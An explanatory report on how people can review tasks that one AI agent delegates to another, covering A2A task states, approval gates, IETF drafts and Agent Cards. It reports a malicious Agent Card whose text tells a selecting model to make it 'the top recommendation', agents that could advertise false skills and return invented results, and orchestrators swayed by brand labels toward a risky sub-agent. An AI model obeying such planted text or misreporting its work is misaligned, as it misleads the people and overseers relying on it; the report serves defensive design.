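# Human review of tasks that one AI agent delegates to another: what approvers need to see before work starts

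## How agents delegate work, and where a person can review it

Human review of delegated tasks means holding a request from one AI agent to another until a person, the approver, has decided whether the work may start. Review matters because agents delete files, send payments and change live databases, and can hand such work to other agents. The approver then has to judge a request that one piece of software wrote for another.

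### Agents, tool calls and delegated tasks

AI agents have no single agreed definition. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from a Singapore government agency, describes agents as commonly having some independence in planning, deciding and acting, and working over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. In the agents discussed here, a language model does the planning. The model itself only produces text, which takes effect through tool calls. A tool call names an operation and its arguments, such as "delete" and a file path, and ordinary software carries it out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, regard typed calls of this sort as the most legible way for an agent to act, because the receiving service can authenticate the caller, check the form of the request and keep a record. However, a correctly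 formed call may still be unauthorised.

An agent can also call another agent. In what IMDA calls the supervisor pattern, one agent coordinates several specialists and calls on each as needed. The specialists can work in parallel, and each can have its own narrow set of tools and permissions, which is safer than giving one agent access to everything. The coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits a goal into parts, works out which parts have to wait for others, looks for an agent able to do each one, and writes the requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that the orchestrator keep splitting until every part has an output that someone can verify, and that each request specify roles, resource limits and how often the receiving agent reports progress. The paper says existing systems rely on simple heuristics, so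 an approver can't count on requests including these details.

This process produces a delegated task, which is the work that a delegating agent requests of a receiving agent, along with its goal, inputs, limits and deadline. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the work, not only a division of a job into pieces. The amount of authority transferred varies a lot. The receiving agent may have to follow a narrow specification exactly, or it may be free to set its own sub-goals and delegate parts of the work to other agents. In the second case, an approver who accepts one agent is in effect also accepting others that nobody has chosen yet.

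From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company's finance agent (the delegating agent) asks a storage agent (the receiving agent) to move 12,400 supplier invoices to an archive and delete the originals by 18:00. The request includes read and delete access to a folder of 41,000 files, 28,600 of which have nothing to do with the task. An employee of the company is the approver.

Two agents built by different vendors need a common format for the exchange. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for how agents discover one another, delegate tasks and return results. Google launched it in April 2025, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

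The Agentic AI Foundation describes the A2A handover as happening without a human broker, so a company that wants an approver in between has to add one. Neither agent can see how the other works internally. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the delegating agent gets a published description of the receiving agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or internal plan. An approver who relies on the same exchange will not see the plan either, unless the receiving agent supplies one. Zhu and Cai conclude that A2A makes agents interoperable without making delegation between them trustworthy, which seems right.

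### Before the task, before the action, after the work

A person can review delegated work at any of three points. Task-level review means judging a whole delegated task before it starts. Action-level review means judging one step, such as a command or a message, just before it runs. A person can also inspect the result after the work is finished. These reviews differ mainly in what the reviewer can see, as the invoice request illustrates.

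Before work starts, every option is still open. The approver can see that the request covers 41,000 files when the task concerns 12,400, and can insist on narrower access. The approver can also ask why the originals must be removed today, or at all. But the approver cannot check the commands, because the storage agent has not written them yet. If the agent later selects files by a name pattern that also matches signed contracts in the same folder, even a careful review of the original request could not have revealed the problem.

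There is some evidence that people engage with requests to approve a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. This gap does not show how often people catch dangerous requests, which a later section covers, because people turn down plans when they would like the work done differently, and most of the single actions are probably harmless. Rejection is also not always so common. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents its own planning tool, reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans from HULA, a different coding system that requires their agreement before it writes anything. In both cases, the plan came from an agent working directly for the person reviewing it. Applying these results to a request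 between two agents is an inference, and perhaps a generous one, since the approver may know much less about what the delegating agent is trying to achieve.

Reviewing a plausible plan can also increase misplaced trust, according to research cited in *Waypoint*. The paper also cites interviews in which developers treated the plan as a substitute for the work, assuming the agent had followed it so that they could spend less effort reading the code. In the invoice example, a reviewer would make the same mistake by approving "move, then delete" and assuming that the deletion happened only after the move.

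In action-level review, the approver sees each command with its arguments, and so can spot the bad name pattern and stop the command before it deletes any contracts. However, the approver does not see the whole task. A command to delete one batch of invoices does not show that the agent also has access to 28,600 unrelated files, because commands reveal only the access they use. Reviewing every action can also take too long. If the storage agent asked about every file separately and the approver spent five seconds on each, approving the deletions alone would take more than 17 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

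Many systems already limit how often an agent asks a person for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agent software, describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run on its own until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then make it stop and ask. This is still action-level review, but a person sees only the actions that the triggers flag, so the review is only as good as the triggers. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only significant steps such as any write to a database, only critical steps such as deleting the database, or nothing at all, in which case an audit may follow.

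Both kinds of advance review can miss some harms because they come from a combination of actions. Suppose that an hour earlier the finance agent had asked a backup agent to drop the same folder from the nightly backup to save space. That request, the archiving request and each deletion all look harmless individually, but together they remove the last means of recovering a file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which volunteers approve or deny a single agent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in delegation, a malicious party can break an illicit goal into innocent-looking sub-tasks, and the intent may become clear only when someone puts the results together. An approver who sees one delegated task at a time will struggle to do that. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible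 for keeping oversight coherent across sub-agents. In the example, that is the company running the finance agent, even if a vendor runs the storage agent.

A review after the work can use facts that did not exist before it. Someone can count the files in the archive, open a sample, and discover that 300 of the copies are corrupt. The files can be copied again if the originals still exist, but if the storage agent has already deleted them, the review can only report the loss. People also take shortcuts at this stage. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that lays out the evidence behind a web agent's answer. Participants verified answers faster and with less effort than without it, but some mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, and accepted the answer without examining whether those steps were correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic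 systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them from one large technology company, and found a similar habit of treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was right. A reviewer with this habit might approve the archive because it contains exactly 12,400 files, even though some are the wrong ones.

The developers in those interviews oversaw the agent at more than one point. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight: setting controls before giving the agent any instruction, planning together with it, watching it work, and reviewing afterwards. The first two come before the work starts, and earlier research had largely overlooked them. A combination is also the obvious answer for the invoices. The approver can permit the copying now, have someone compare the copies with the originals while mistakes can still be corrected, and then treat the deletion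 as a second task with its own decision.

### What to ask about a task

Whether a request is worth this much effort depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics by which delegated tasks differ. They wrote the list to analyse delegation in general, with a human or an AI on either side, not as a form for approvers, so the questions in the table are an interpretation. The last column applies these questions to the invented request.

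| Characteristic | The approver's question | The invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: importance, and severity of failure | How bad is it if this goes wrong? | The company might be unable to document what it paid |
| Reversibility: how far the effects can be undone | Can we get back to where we started? | After copying, yes; after deletion, only from a backup |
| Verifiability: difficulty and cost of checking the outcome | How will anyone know that it worked? | Comparing copies with originals is cheap while both exist |
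| Duration: expected running time | Can it finish in time, and how long will the agent be at work? | The deadline is 18:00; the running time needs an estimate |
| Resource requirements: computing, tools, data access, human skills | What does it need to touch? | 12,400 files, though the request covers 41,000 |
| Constraints: operational, ethical and legal limits | What must it not do? | Record-keeping rules may forbid deleting some originals |
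| Uncertainty: ambiguity in the inputs, surroundings or chance of success | What is still unclear? | Which 12,400 files, and who drew up the list? |
| Complexity: number of steps and reasoning involved | Can I follow what will happen? | A few simple operations, repeated many times |
| Contextuality: amount and sensitivity of background information | What will the receiving agent learn? | Suppliers' prices and bank details |
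| Cost: money or computation | Is it worth the price? | Probably small |
| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of preference | Whose judgement decides whether it is done well? | Hardly anyone's, once the list of files is right |

Reversibility is probably the most important of these characteristics. Tomašev and colleagues list deleting a database, executing a trade and sending an external email as examples of irreversible tasks, and they want stricter "liability firebreaks" around such tasks. A firebreak is a point in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the human for new authority. Liability is of little help to a company whose own agents are doing the deleting, so the useful option in that case is to halt and ask.

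The harder a task is to verify, the more the approver has to take on trust. When checking is easy and conclusive, as with a mathematical proof or code with a good set of tests, it matters less who does the work. When checking is difficult, as with open-ended research, the approver needs either a receiving agent with a strong record or a budget for careful human inspection. The invoice task is unusual because it is easy to verify until the originals disappear and much harder afterward. It may be a mistake to give a whole task a single rating for a characteristic such as verifiability or reversibility, because its steps can differ. If nine-tenths of a request is reversible, a summary that averages its steps would mislead the approver about the tenth that isn't.

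Resource requirements and duration are easier to state, and a careful approver would read them together, because a delete permission carries less risk when it lasts ten minutes than when it lasts an afternoon. Mismatches are also easiest to spot in resource requirements, since the approver needs no technical knowledge to notice that 41,000 is more than 12,400.

Dayos, an automation firm whose case IMDA includes in its framework, uses a short version of such a list to decide where people review. It scored each type of internal IT ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, are minor and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the mapping between two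 systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes production deployments and changes to permissions. Under this scheme, copying the invoices would belong in the first or second group, while deleting the originals without a tested backup might belong in the third.

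## How receiving a task is kept separate from approving it

When the finance agent asks the storage agent to archive and delete the invoices, software first records that the request has arrived. This record does not authorize any work. Approval comes later, if at all, when a person decides that a particular version of the task may run within stated limits. Hours may pass between arrival and approval. A system can keep the two steps separate with a state machine, a fixed list of the conditions a request can be in, with rules about who may move it from one to the next.

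### From arrival to finish

No standard prescribes the exact sequence in this table. The "gate" is software between the two agents that controls what the receiving agent can access, so neither agent can change a state on its own.

| Change of state | Who may trigger it | What the gate records |
|---|---|---|
| New → received | The delegating agent, by sending the request | Time, exact content, claimed sender, request number |
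| Received → checked | The gate, if the form and the sender's identity are in order | Verified sender, checks applied |
| Received → refused | The gate, if a check fails | The fault |
| Checked → awaiting review | The gate, under a company rule that calls for a person | The rule, the approver notified, when the wait ends |
| Awaiting review → approved | The approver | Name, time, version of the request, limits |
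| Awaiting review → refused | The approver | Name, time, reason |
| Awaiting review → expired | The gate's clock | Time, and the fact that nobody decided |
| Approved → running | The gate, after repeating any check whose result may have changed | Start time, access opened |
| Running → finished | The gate, on the receiving agent's report or an order to stop | Outcome, including partial completion, and what changed |

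If no rule requires a person to approve a request, it goes directly from checked to running. Someone still made a decision, but earlier and about a whole class of requests.

The most dangerous shortcut is to use one state, usually called "accepted", for both receiving a task and approving it. Suppose the storage agent replies "accepted" when the invoice request arrives. The finance agent may assume the work is under way and point the accounts system at an archive that is still empty. Or the storage agent's own software may treat the reply as permission and start deleting before the approver has read the request. The second mistake is worse, and it is hard to find afterwards because the log shows "accepted" whether or not anyone approved the task.

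Merging other steps does less damage but is easier to do. If the gate forwards requests before checking the sender, the approver may see the finance agent's name on a request that another program wrote. Checking the sender doesn't establish whether the company wants the invoices deleted. If passing that check counts as approval, anyone who steals the finance agent's credentials can have files deleted, and so can the finance agent when it makes a mistake.

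"Approved" and "running" need to be separate states because work may start long after the decision, even if the two look the same when it starts within a second. If the storage agent is busy until 16:00, somebody may have withdrawn the finance agent's access before then, and a gate without a separate "approved" state has no natural moment to check again. "Refused" and "expired" also need to be separate states. A refusal means the finance agent should not send the same request again, while expiry means only that nobody decided. A company that counts expired requests as refusals will also overestimate how strict its approvers are.

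### Two older ways of answering a request

Web servers have long been able to confirm that they have received a request without committing to carry it out. Under HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, they do this by replying with status code 202. The current HTTP standard, RFC 9110 from 2022, deliberately leaves the outcome open, because the action may turn out not to be allowed when the server comes to process it. HTTP can't send a second status code later for the same request, so the server should point the caller to a place where it can check progress. This meaning suits a reply confirming that a task has arrived, but the code's official name, "Accepted", could be mistaken for approval.

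The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for an earlier generation of software agents, gave agreement its own message in its 2002 Request protocol. One agent sends a "request" message, and the other answers with either "refuse" or "agree". If it agrees, it later reports whether it finished or failed. An agent that follows the protocol therefore can't mistake delivery of a request for agreement to carry it out.

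FIPA's design has two weaknesses as a model for human approval. The receiving agent may leave out "agree" when it expects to finish quickly, as it would when deleting a folder. The agreement also shows only that the agent is willing to do the work, not that a person has permitted it. An agent can attach a condition to its agreement, so the storage agent could agree to act only once the approver says yes, but nothing outside the agent would enforce that condition. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use different words for hearing an instruction and for committing to follow it, as a later section describes.

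### Where A2A can hold a task

Version 1.0 of A2A defines nine task states. Ghumare sorts them into two active states, two interrupted states, four terminal states that a task can't leave, and a placeholder for "unknown". The middle column summarises the definitions in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, and the last column matches them to the sequence above.

| A2A state | Meaning | Nearest state in the sequence |
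|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Received; could also cover checked and awaiting review |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Running |
| Input required | The agent needs more input from the user | None |
| Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or permission | Awaiting review, if no work has started |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to do the task | Refused |
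| Canceled | The task ended before completion | Withdrawn, or perhaps expired |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | Finished |
| Failed | The task finished with an error | Finished |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | None |

None of A2A's nine task states means that a task is waiting for a person before work begins, or that a person has approved it. A task moves to "working" whether a person has just approved it or nobody has looked at it, so an auditor who reads only the states can't tell which happened.

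The "authorization required" state is the closest fit, although its short definition is misleading. The specification's list of states and Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, both define it as "authentication is required to proceed", which suggests a login. Another part of the specification uses the state more broadly, with examples that include an agent that needs human approval before a destructive action.

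The simplest way to hold a task is to leave it in the submitted state. The storage agent acknowledges the request and then does nothing until the approver decides. But the finance agent can't tell from this state whether its task is waiting for a person, waiting for a free processor, or stuck. By default, an agent that sends a request waits for the reply until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. Submitted is neither, so the connection stays open for as long as the approver takes. Ghumare thinks this default is the most likely cause of agent calls that time out. The finance agent can ask for an immediate reply instead, but the storage agent can't rely on it to do so. Another part of the A2A specification requires the send operation to return immediately and doesn't mention the default, so it's worth testing what a given software library does.

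The input-required state is poorly suited to holding a task for approval. The delegating agent resumes the task by sending another message, so the finance agent would be answering a question about its own request.

The "authorization required" state works better, as long as the storage agent enters it before touching any files. The finance agent's call then returns, because the state counts as an interruption. The storage agent has to attach an explanation of what it needs, which could name the approver's team and say when the wait ends. The specification covers this state under work already in progress, but its rules don't require the work to have begun.

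In this state, however, the delegating agent is responsible for getting authorization, and it may contact a person, ask another agent or service, or supply the authorization itself. If the company wants a human decision, the storage agent must get that decision from the company's approval system and ignore any assurance from the finance agent. The specification allows this, since an agent may also contact a person directly, and credentials normally arrive through a separate channel.

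If a vendor runs the storage agent, the company may not be able to change how it behaves, but it could put a gateway in front of it. To the finance agent, the gateway would look like any other A2A agent. The gateway would hold the task in the "authorization required" state and send nothing to the vendor until the approver agreed. If the approver refused, the vendor would never see the suppliers' bank details in the request. The specification does not describe this arrangement, which is inferred from how the protocol works.

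In all these arrangements, the task's state is only a label, so a faulty storage agent can delete files while its task shows "authorization required". The company prevents this by withholding delete permission until the task is approved.

The gate also needs a way to identify which requests to hold. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an August 2026 article by AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, an A2A request has no field that names the operation. The receiving agent infers what to do from free text, so the gate cannot reliably apply a rule such as "hold every deletion". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the actions and resources it intends to use, but nobody has registered one. Until someone does, a cautious company could hold every request to an agent that can delete things.

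### How a pause travels up a chain

When a task passes through several agents, the one that needs permission may have no contact with the person who can give it. A2A deals with this by letting each delegating agent pause its own task and pass the request up the chain.

AGNTCY illustrates this with an on-call engineer who asks an orchestrator to find out why a shop's checkout has become slow, and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator opens a task and delegates the diagnosis to a specialist agent, which opens a second task. The specialist reads logs and queries the monitoring system, both of which company policy permits. It then concludes that restarting the payments service would solve the problem, but restarts require human approval. The specialist moves its task to the "authorization required" state, with a message that names the restart. The orchestrator can't approve the restart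 either, so it moves its own task to the same state. The engineer now sees one specific action and the objective that led to it.

If the engineer agrees, a separate service issues a credential for this restart. The specialist presents the credential to the server that controls the infrastructure, and that server checks both the credential and the company's policy again before it acts. Ideally, the credential stops working when the task closes.

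Only part of this design exists so far. A2A 1.0 defines the pause and how it moves up the chain, and AGNTCY's software can stop a tool call and ask a person on a registered device. But this prompt is not yet linked to A2A's pause, and there is no common format yet for the resulting permission. The idea already works within a single framework. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a question from an agent inside a nested group pauses the outer group and goes to the caller. The work resumes from the same point after the answer.

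The engineer in this example is doing action-level review, since the specialist has already been working for some time when it asks for approval. The same relay should work for a whole delegated task if the receiving agent pauses when the task arrives, but this is an inference. The approver would then see only the request, without a diagnosis like the specialist's.

An approval request can also become distorted as it passes up a chain of agents. Under the A2A specification, an agent that passes a pause upwards should explain what authorization it needs, but it doesn't have to repeat the explanation it received. After three or four agents, the approver may be reading a summary of a summary, with "restart the payments service during trading hours" reduced to "apply the fix". Sending the original request up the chain unchanged, alongside any summary, would be safer.

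The answer can return by a different route. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that asked, because otherwise every agent in between could read them. The specialist may then resume work without telling the orchestrator. Unless the orchestrator subscribes to updates or keeps checking, its task may still show a pause after the payments service has resumed work. An engineer who checks only the orchestrator's task could conclude that there is still time to refuse.

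Agents must also not treat the pause as permission. Ghumare presents this rule as part of the A2A specification, while AGNTCY quotes it from the current working draft. The rule may therefore be missing from the released text, but developers should follow it anyway.

### Two Internet-Drafts that add the missing states

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 are meant to fill these gaps. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. Neither is a standard, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF's entry for the January version of *Agent Interaction & Delegation Protocol (AIDP)* (Vandoulas, 2026) shows no publication stream, so no IETF group had taken it up at that point.

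AIDP's July version comes close to the sequence described above. Vandoulas defines thirteen states, including "pending approval", which means that the request has passed its automatic checks and is waiting for a decision. A2A has no state with this meaning. Agents can ask to pause or cancel a request, but only the Execution Boundary, a component outside the agents, can change its state. The boundary records the time, the old state, the new state and the cause of each change.

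A request must wait for approval if the permission behind it requires approval, if local policy requires it for that kind of action or level of risk, or if an earlier link in the delegation chain requires it. Under the last condition, a finance director could require approval when delegating work to the finance agent, and that requirement would still apply two agents later. The boundary must also tell the requesting agent that its request is on hold, so that the agent doesn't assume the request was lost.

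The approver's decision has its own record, with an identifier, the approver's verified identity, the decision and the time. Vandoulas also recommends a digital signature. Neither the requesting agent nor any other agent in the delegation chain may be the approver. A refusal or a missed deadline moves the request to "cancelled", and an error code shows which occurred. The "rejected" state covers only requests that fail the automatic checks. This separates faulty requests from unwanted ones, but anyone counting refusals will need the error codes.

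Vandoulas calls the mechanism a human approval gate, but the approver may be a "policy engine", which is software that applies rules. Anyone reading the log therefore has to check who the approver was before concluding that a person looked at a request marked "approved". The list of permitted changes is also incomplete. It allows a request to move from "approved" only to "accepted", but another rule requires the boundary to cancel any request that has not started if somebody revokes the permission behind it. An implementer would have to add a way to cancel approved requests, because a separate "approved" state should catch revocations between approval and start.

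*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) starts instead from the question of who is responsible for a task. The draft, which its author calls intentionally incomplete, adds a layer to existing protocols such as A2A. In this layer, a person or an agent can accept or decline an offer of responsibility. The underlying protocol separately tracks whether the work is running. A slow answer from a person therefore doesn't count as a failure of the task, and taking responsibility away from someone doesn't automatically stop work already in progress. An agent that delegates part of a task keeps its own responsibility while the next agent decides whether to accept a share.

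Okutomi also distinguishes the person responsible for a message from the software that sent it. If the approver's email assistant answers "yes, go ahead", the record lists both the approver and the assistant. This would be useful in any approval log, since a company may want to know how many of its approvals came from an assistant. But the overlay has no approval gate. A person's answer is added to the conversation history without changing who is responsible, and whether the work may start depends on the underlying protocol. Okutomi reports that public code already covers responsibility and conversation records, while the part that tracks running work is still in development.

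"Accepted" has several meanings across the two drafts. In AIDP, an "accepted" request has authorization to run. But when an agent submits a request over the web, the AIDP server answers with HTTP's "202 Accepted", even if the request must still wait for a person to review it. In Okutomi's overlay, "accepted" means that someone has taken responsibility, and it is also the name of a state in the development code for running work. A programmer connecting these systems could easily map one "accepted" to another and start work that nobody had approved. It is probably best to use "received" and "approved" instead.

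### Duplicate, withdrawn and amended requests

A request can also change, or appear twice, while it waits. Duplicates usually happen because a reply is lost. For example, the finance agent sends its request, the connection times out before the approver answers, and the agent sends the request again. Under the A2A specification, an agent may use the identifier on each message to recognise a repeat, but doesn't have to. The approver could then find two identical requests and approve one and refuse the other, and the storage agent would still have permission to delete the invoices.

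Vandoulas is stricter. Each request has a number that nobody may use again, and the boundary must never run a request with the same number twice. If the first attempt has already produced a result, the boundary should return it or give the agent a way to retrieve it. Okutomi likewise has the sender check whether its first message got through before retrying, and use the original identifier for any retry. But the overlay's code can't yet look up a result after a lost reply, so this part remains a plan.

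Comparing request numbers won't catch an agent that resends a request under a new number, as it might after a refusal. Vandoulas forbids this and suggests keeping a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content, of each failed request. Read literally, this check would never find a match, because the content includes the request's number and timestamp, which change each time. The draft also leaves the check to the agent's host software, which it otherwise treats as untrusted. A more reliable gate would itself compare the sender, action and files with those of earlier requests, and show the approver when a colleague has already refused the same request.

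Withdrawing a request is simple while it waits, since no work has started. The gate closes the request, removes it from the approver's list and keeps the record. Withdrawal is harder to handle when it arrives just as the approver presses "approve". One component has to decide which came first, and in AIDP that is the Execution Boundary. If it records the withdrawal first, the request is in a terminal state, and the boundary must reject the approval as an invalid change. If it records the approval first, it can still cancel the request before work begins. Once work begins, a cancellation may come too late. A storage agent stopped halfway through a deletion has already deleted half the files, and A2A describes cancelling as an attempt that may not succeed.

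In Okutomi's overlay, an approver can correct or withdraw an earlier answer, but the original stays in the history, so no one can rewrite the log to make it look as if the approver had refused from the start. A correction that affects work in progress counts as a new operation and needs its own authorization.

Amendments carry the greatest risk, because A2A allows a delegating agent to refine an existing task by sending more messages under the same task number, even while the task waits for authorization. Suppose the approver is reading a request to archive 12,400 invoices when the finance agent adds, "and the signed contracts in the same folder". If the approval refers only to the task number, it now appears to cover the contracts too. The task's history may not show what the approver saw, since an A2A agent chooses which messages to keep.

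AIDP avoids this by tying each approval to the exact content of the request, so any later change creates a new request that needs its own approval. The gate should apply the same rule to requests that are still waiting. It should store each version, close the old one when a new one arrives, and reject any approval that refers to an old version. If the approver objects to the 28,600 unrelated files and the finance agent sends a narrower request, the new version should go through the same checks as the first, with the changes marked so the approver doesn't have to reread everything.

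## Declared capabilities: what the agent can do and what it would be allowed to do

Once the approver has a fixed version of the request and the gate has checked its sender, the approver must judge the storage agent's capability. This can mean competence, which is whether the agent can do the job well, or authority, which is what it could access or change while doing it. A review screen can easily blur the two. For example, "This agent can delete files" might mean that it deletes files reliably, or only that it has permission to delete them.

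Better testing helps when an agent lacks competence, but an agent with too much authority needs narrower access. A very competent agent with delete access to 41,000 files can still destroy the 28,600 unrelated to the invoices if its instructions are ambiguous or someone tricks it. Even a clumsy agent can ruin only 12,400 files if those are all it can reach.

Competence and authority also require different evidence. The best evidence of competence is a record of similar tasks whose results somebody other than the agent checked or, failing that, a trial on 50 of the invoices. Evidence of authority comes from the system that enforces it, in this case the file store's list of permissions, and a technician can confirm it by trying to open a file that should be out of reach. The agent's own description is weak evidence of competence and is unnecessary as evidence of authority, which software can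 look up.

### What an Agent Card contains

In A2A, a provider describes its agent in an Agent Card, a structured file that it usually publishes at a standard address on its web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts fourteen fields in version 1.0, eight of them required. The table groups these fields and gives invented entries for the storage agent.

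| Field | Required? | The storage agent's card | What an approver can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description | Yes | "Archive Agent: moves and removes business records" | How the provider presents the agent |
| Provider | No | The vendor's name and web address | Who supposedly runs it |
| Version | Yes | 2.3.0 | Whether earlier results came from the same release |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | A web address and message format | Where the company's data would go |
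| Capabilities | Yes | Streaming updates: yes | Which optional A2A features work |
| Skills | Yes | "archive-files" and "delete-files", with descriptions, keywords and sample requests | The competence the provider claims |
| Default input and output formats | Yes | PDF in, text out | Which files it can handle |
| Security schemes, security requirements | No | Login method and permissions for callers | What the finance agent needs in order to call it |
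| Signatures | No | A cryptographic signature | Who published the card, if the key is trustworthy |
| Documentation address, icon | No | A link and a logo | Very little |

Two of these field names are easy to misread. The "capabilities" field lists only protocol features such as streaming, not what the agent is competent or authorized to do. The security requirements describe what a caller must present to reach the agent, and a provider can also set them for individual skills. They don't describe what the agent can access inside the company, and no other standard field on the card shows the storage agent's access to the company's files. A review screen that copied the security requirements under the heading "Permissions" would therefore mislead the approver.

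An agent's declared skills are the closest thing to evidence of its competence, but they are weak evidence. Google Cloud's developer reference calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", meaning behaviour the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare points out that A2A gives skills no shared meaning, so matching a task to an agent still takes a model's judgement or a company's own list. For example, two vendors could both offer an "archive" skill that copies files, where only one deletes the originals afterwards.

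Approvers may not see the whole card either. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page defines a trimmed version that keeps only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. A review screen built on that version couldn't show the provider or signature, even if the original card had both.

Cards also contain free text that a model reads when it chooses an agent, so providers have a reason to write text that will influence the choice. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people reviewed each card, and the final ratings were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent called Einstein, included the instruction that it "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. The reviewers judged the text without running the agents, so a benign rating doesn't mean that an agent has the capabilities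 listed on its card.

A company could have a model screen the cards before an approver sees them, but the results depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged 89.3% of the 28 doubtful cards and 5.0% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every doubtful card but also 45.7% of the benign ones. Approvers would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on almost half of the benign cards.

### What a valid signature proves

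To sign a card, the provider puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, then computes a signature from that text with a private key. Anyone who receives the card can rebuild the standard form and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the content, such as the address that receives requests. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing optional and recommends that callers verify at least one signature before trusting a card.

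A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this content, but not that the content is true, because a provider can also sign a false description. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the A2A specification and found that this problem remains even if everyone follows every rule and turns on every optional safeguard. A provider could advertise a skill its agent lacks, receive confidential data and return invented results without causing a protocol error. In the invoice example, the storage agent could report 12,400 archived files without having copied any.

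Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent parties sign individual skills. Someone other than the vendor would then vouch for each claimed skill, but the signature would not guarantee the approver how the agent will behave during this task.

The source of the public key also matters. A signature can include the address of the key needed to check it. If the gate accepts any key it finds there, the check shows only that the card matches a key the publisher chose. The specification also allows callers to keep a list of trusted keys, which is safer. Even with such a list, both Ghumare and AGNTCY stress that checking who published something is separate from deciding whether to trust them. A review card that reads "Signed by the storage vendor, using a key we hold on file" is therefore more accurate than one that reads "Verified agent".

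Proof of identity may even do harm if it makes an agent seem more credible than it is. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in orchestrating models, not in people. Each orchestrator could call on four sub-agents, one with a risky goal, and the researchers could change a sub-agent's label without changing its model. When labels accurately showed which sub-agents came from the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When those labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6%. The effect on final actions was smaller, with the risky response determining the action in 18.1% of tasks under accurate labels and 25.3% under reversed ones.

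Mao and colleagues also tested defences with one orchestrating model in three agent frameworks. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine raised the end-of-task harm score from 17.6 to 24.1 in one framework, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and negligibly, from 16.7 to 16.9, in the third. The researchers attribute this to the proof making the labels more convincing while the risky sub-agent kept its goal. Hiding the labels improved most measures, but the harm score still rose slightly in two frameworks.

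If the finance agent behaves like these orchestrators, it may have chosen the storage agent because of its name before the approver sees anything. This experiment can't show whether a "verified" badge sways human approvers in the same way. Either way, the approver should see the vendor's name, since the vendor might receive suppliers' bank details, but should use it only to identify who runs the agent.

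### Can an agent predict its own success?

An estimate such as "94% likely to succeed" seems more useful than a general list of skills because it concerns the task at hand. Approvers need that estimate before the work begins, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) notes that researchers have paid much more attention to the confidence models express after producing an answer.

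*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' predicted and actual success on 100 difficult programming tasks. Before work started, each model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. It could read the code but not change or run it. All three models tested were overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99% and succeeded on 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%.

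Estimates that are always too high could still help an approver if they were higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The estimates made before starting scored 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, even the two higher scores could be due to chance.

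Asking several models didn't help either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Telling a model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence, but an approver has no finished work for it to examine.

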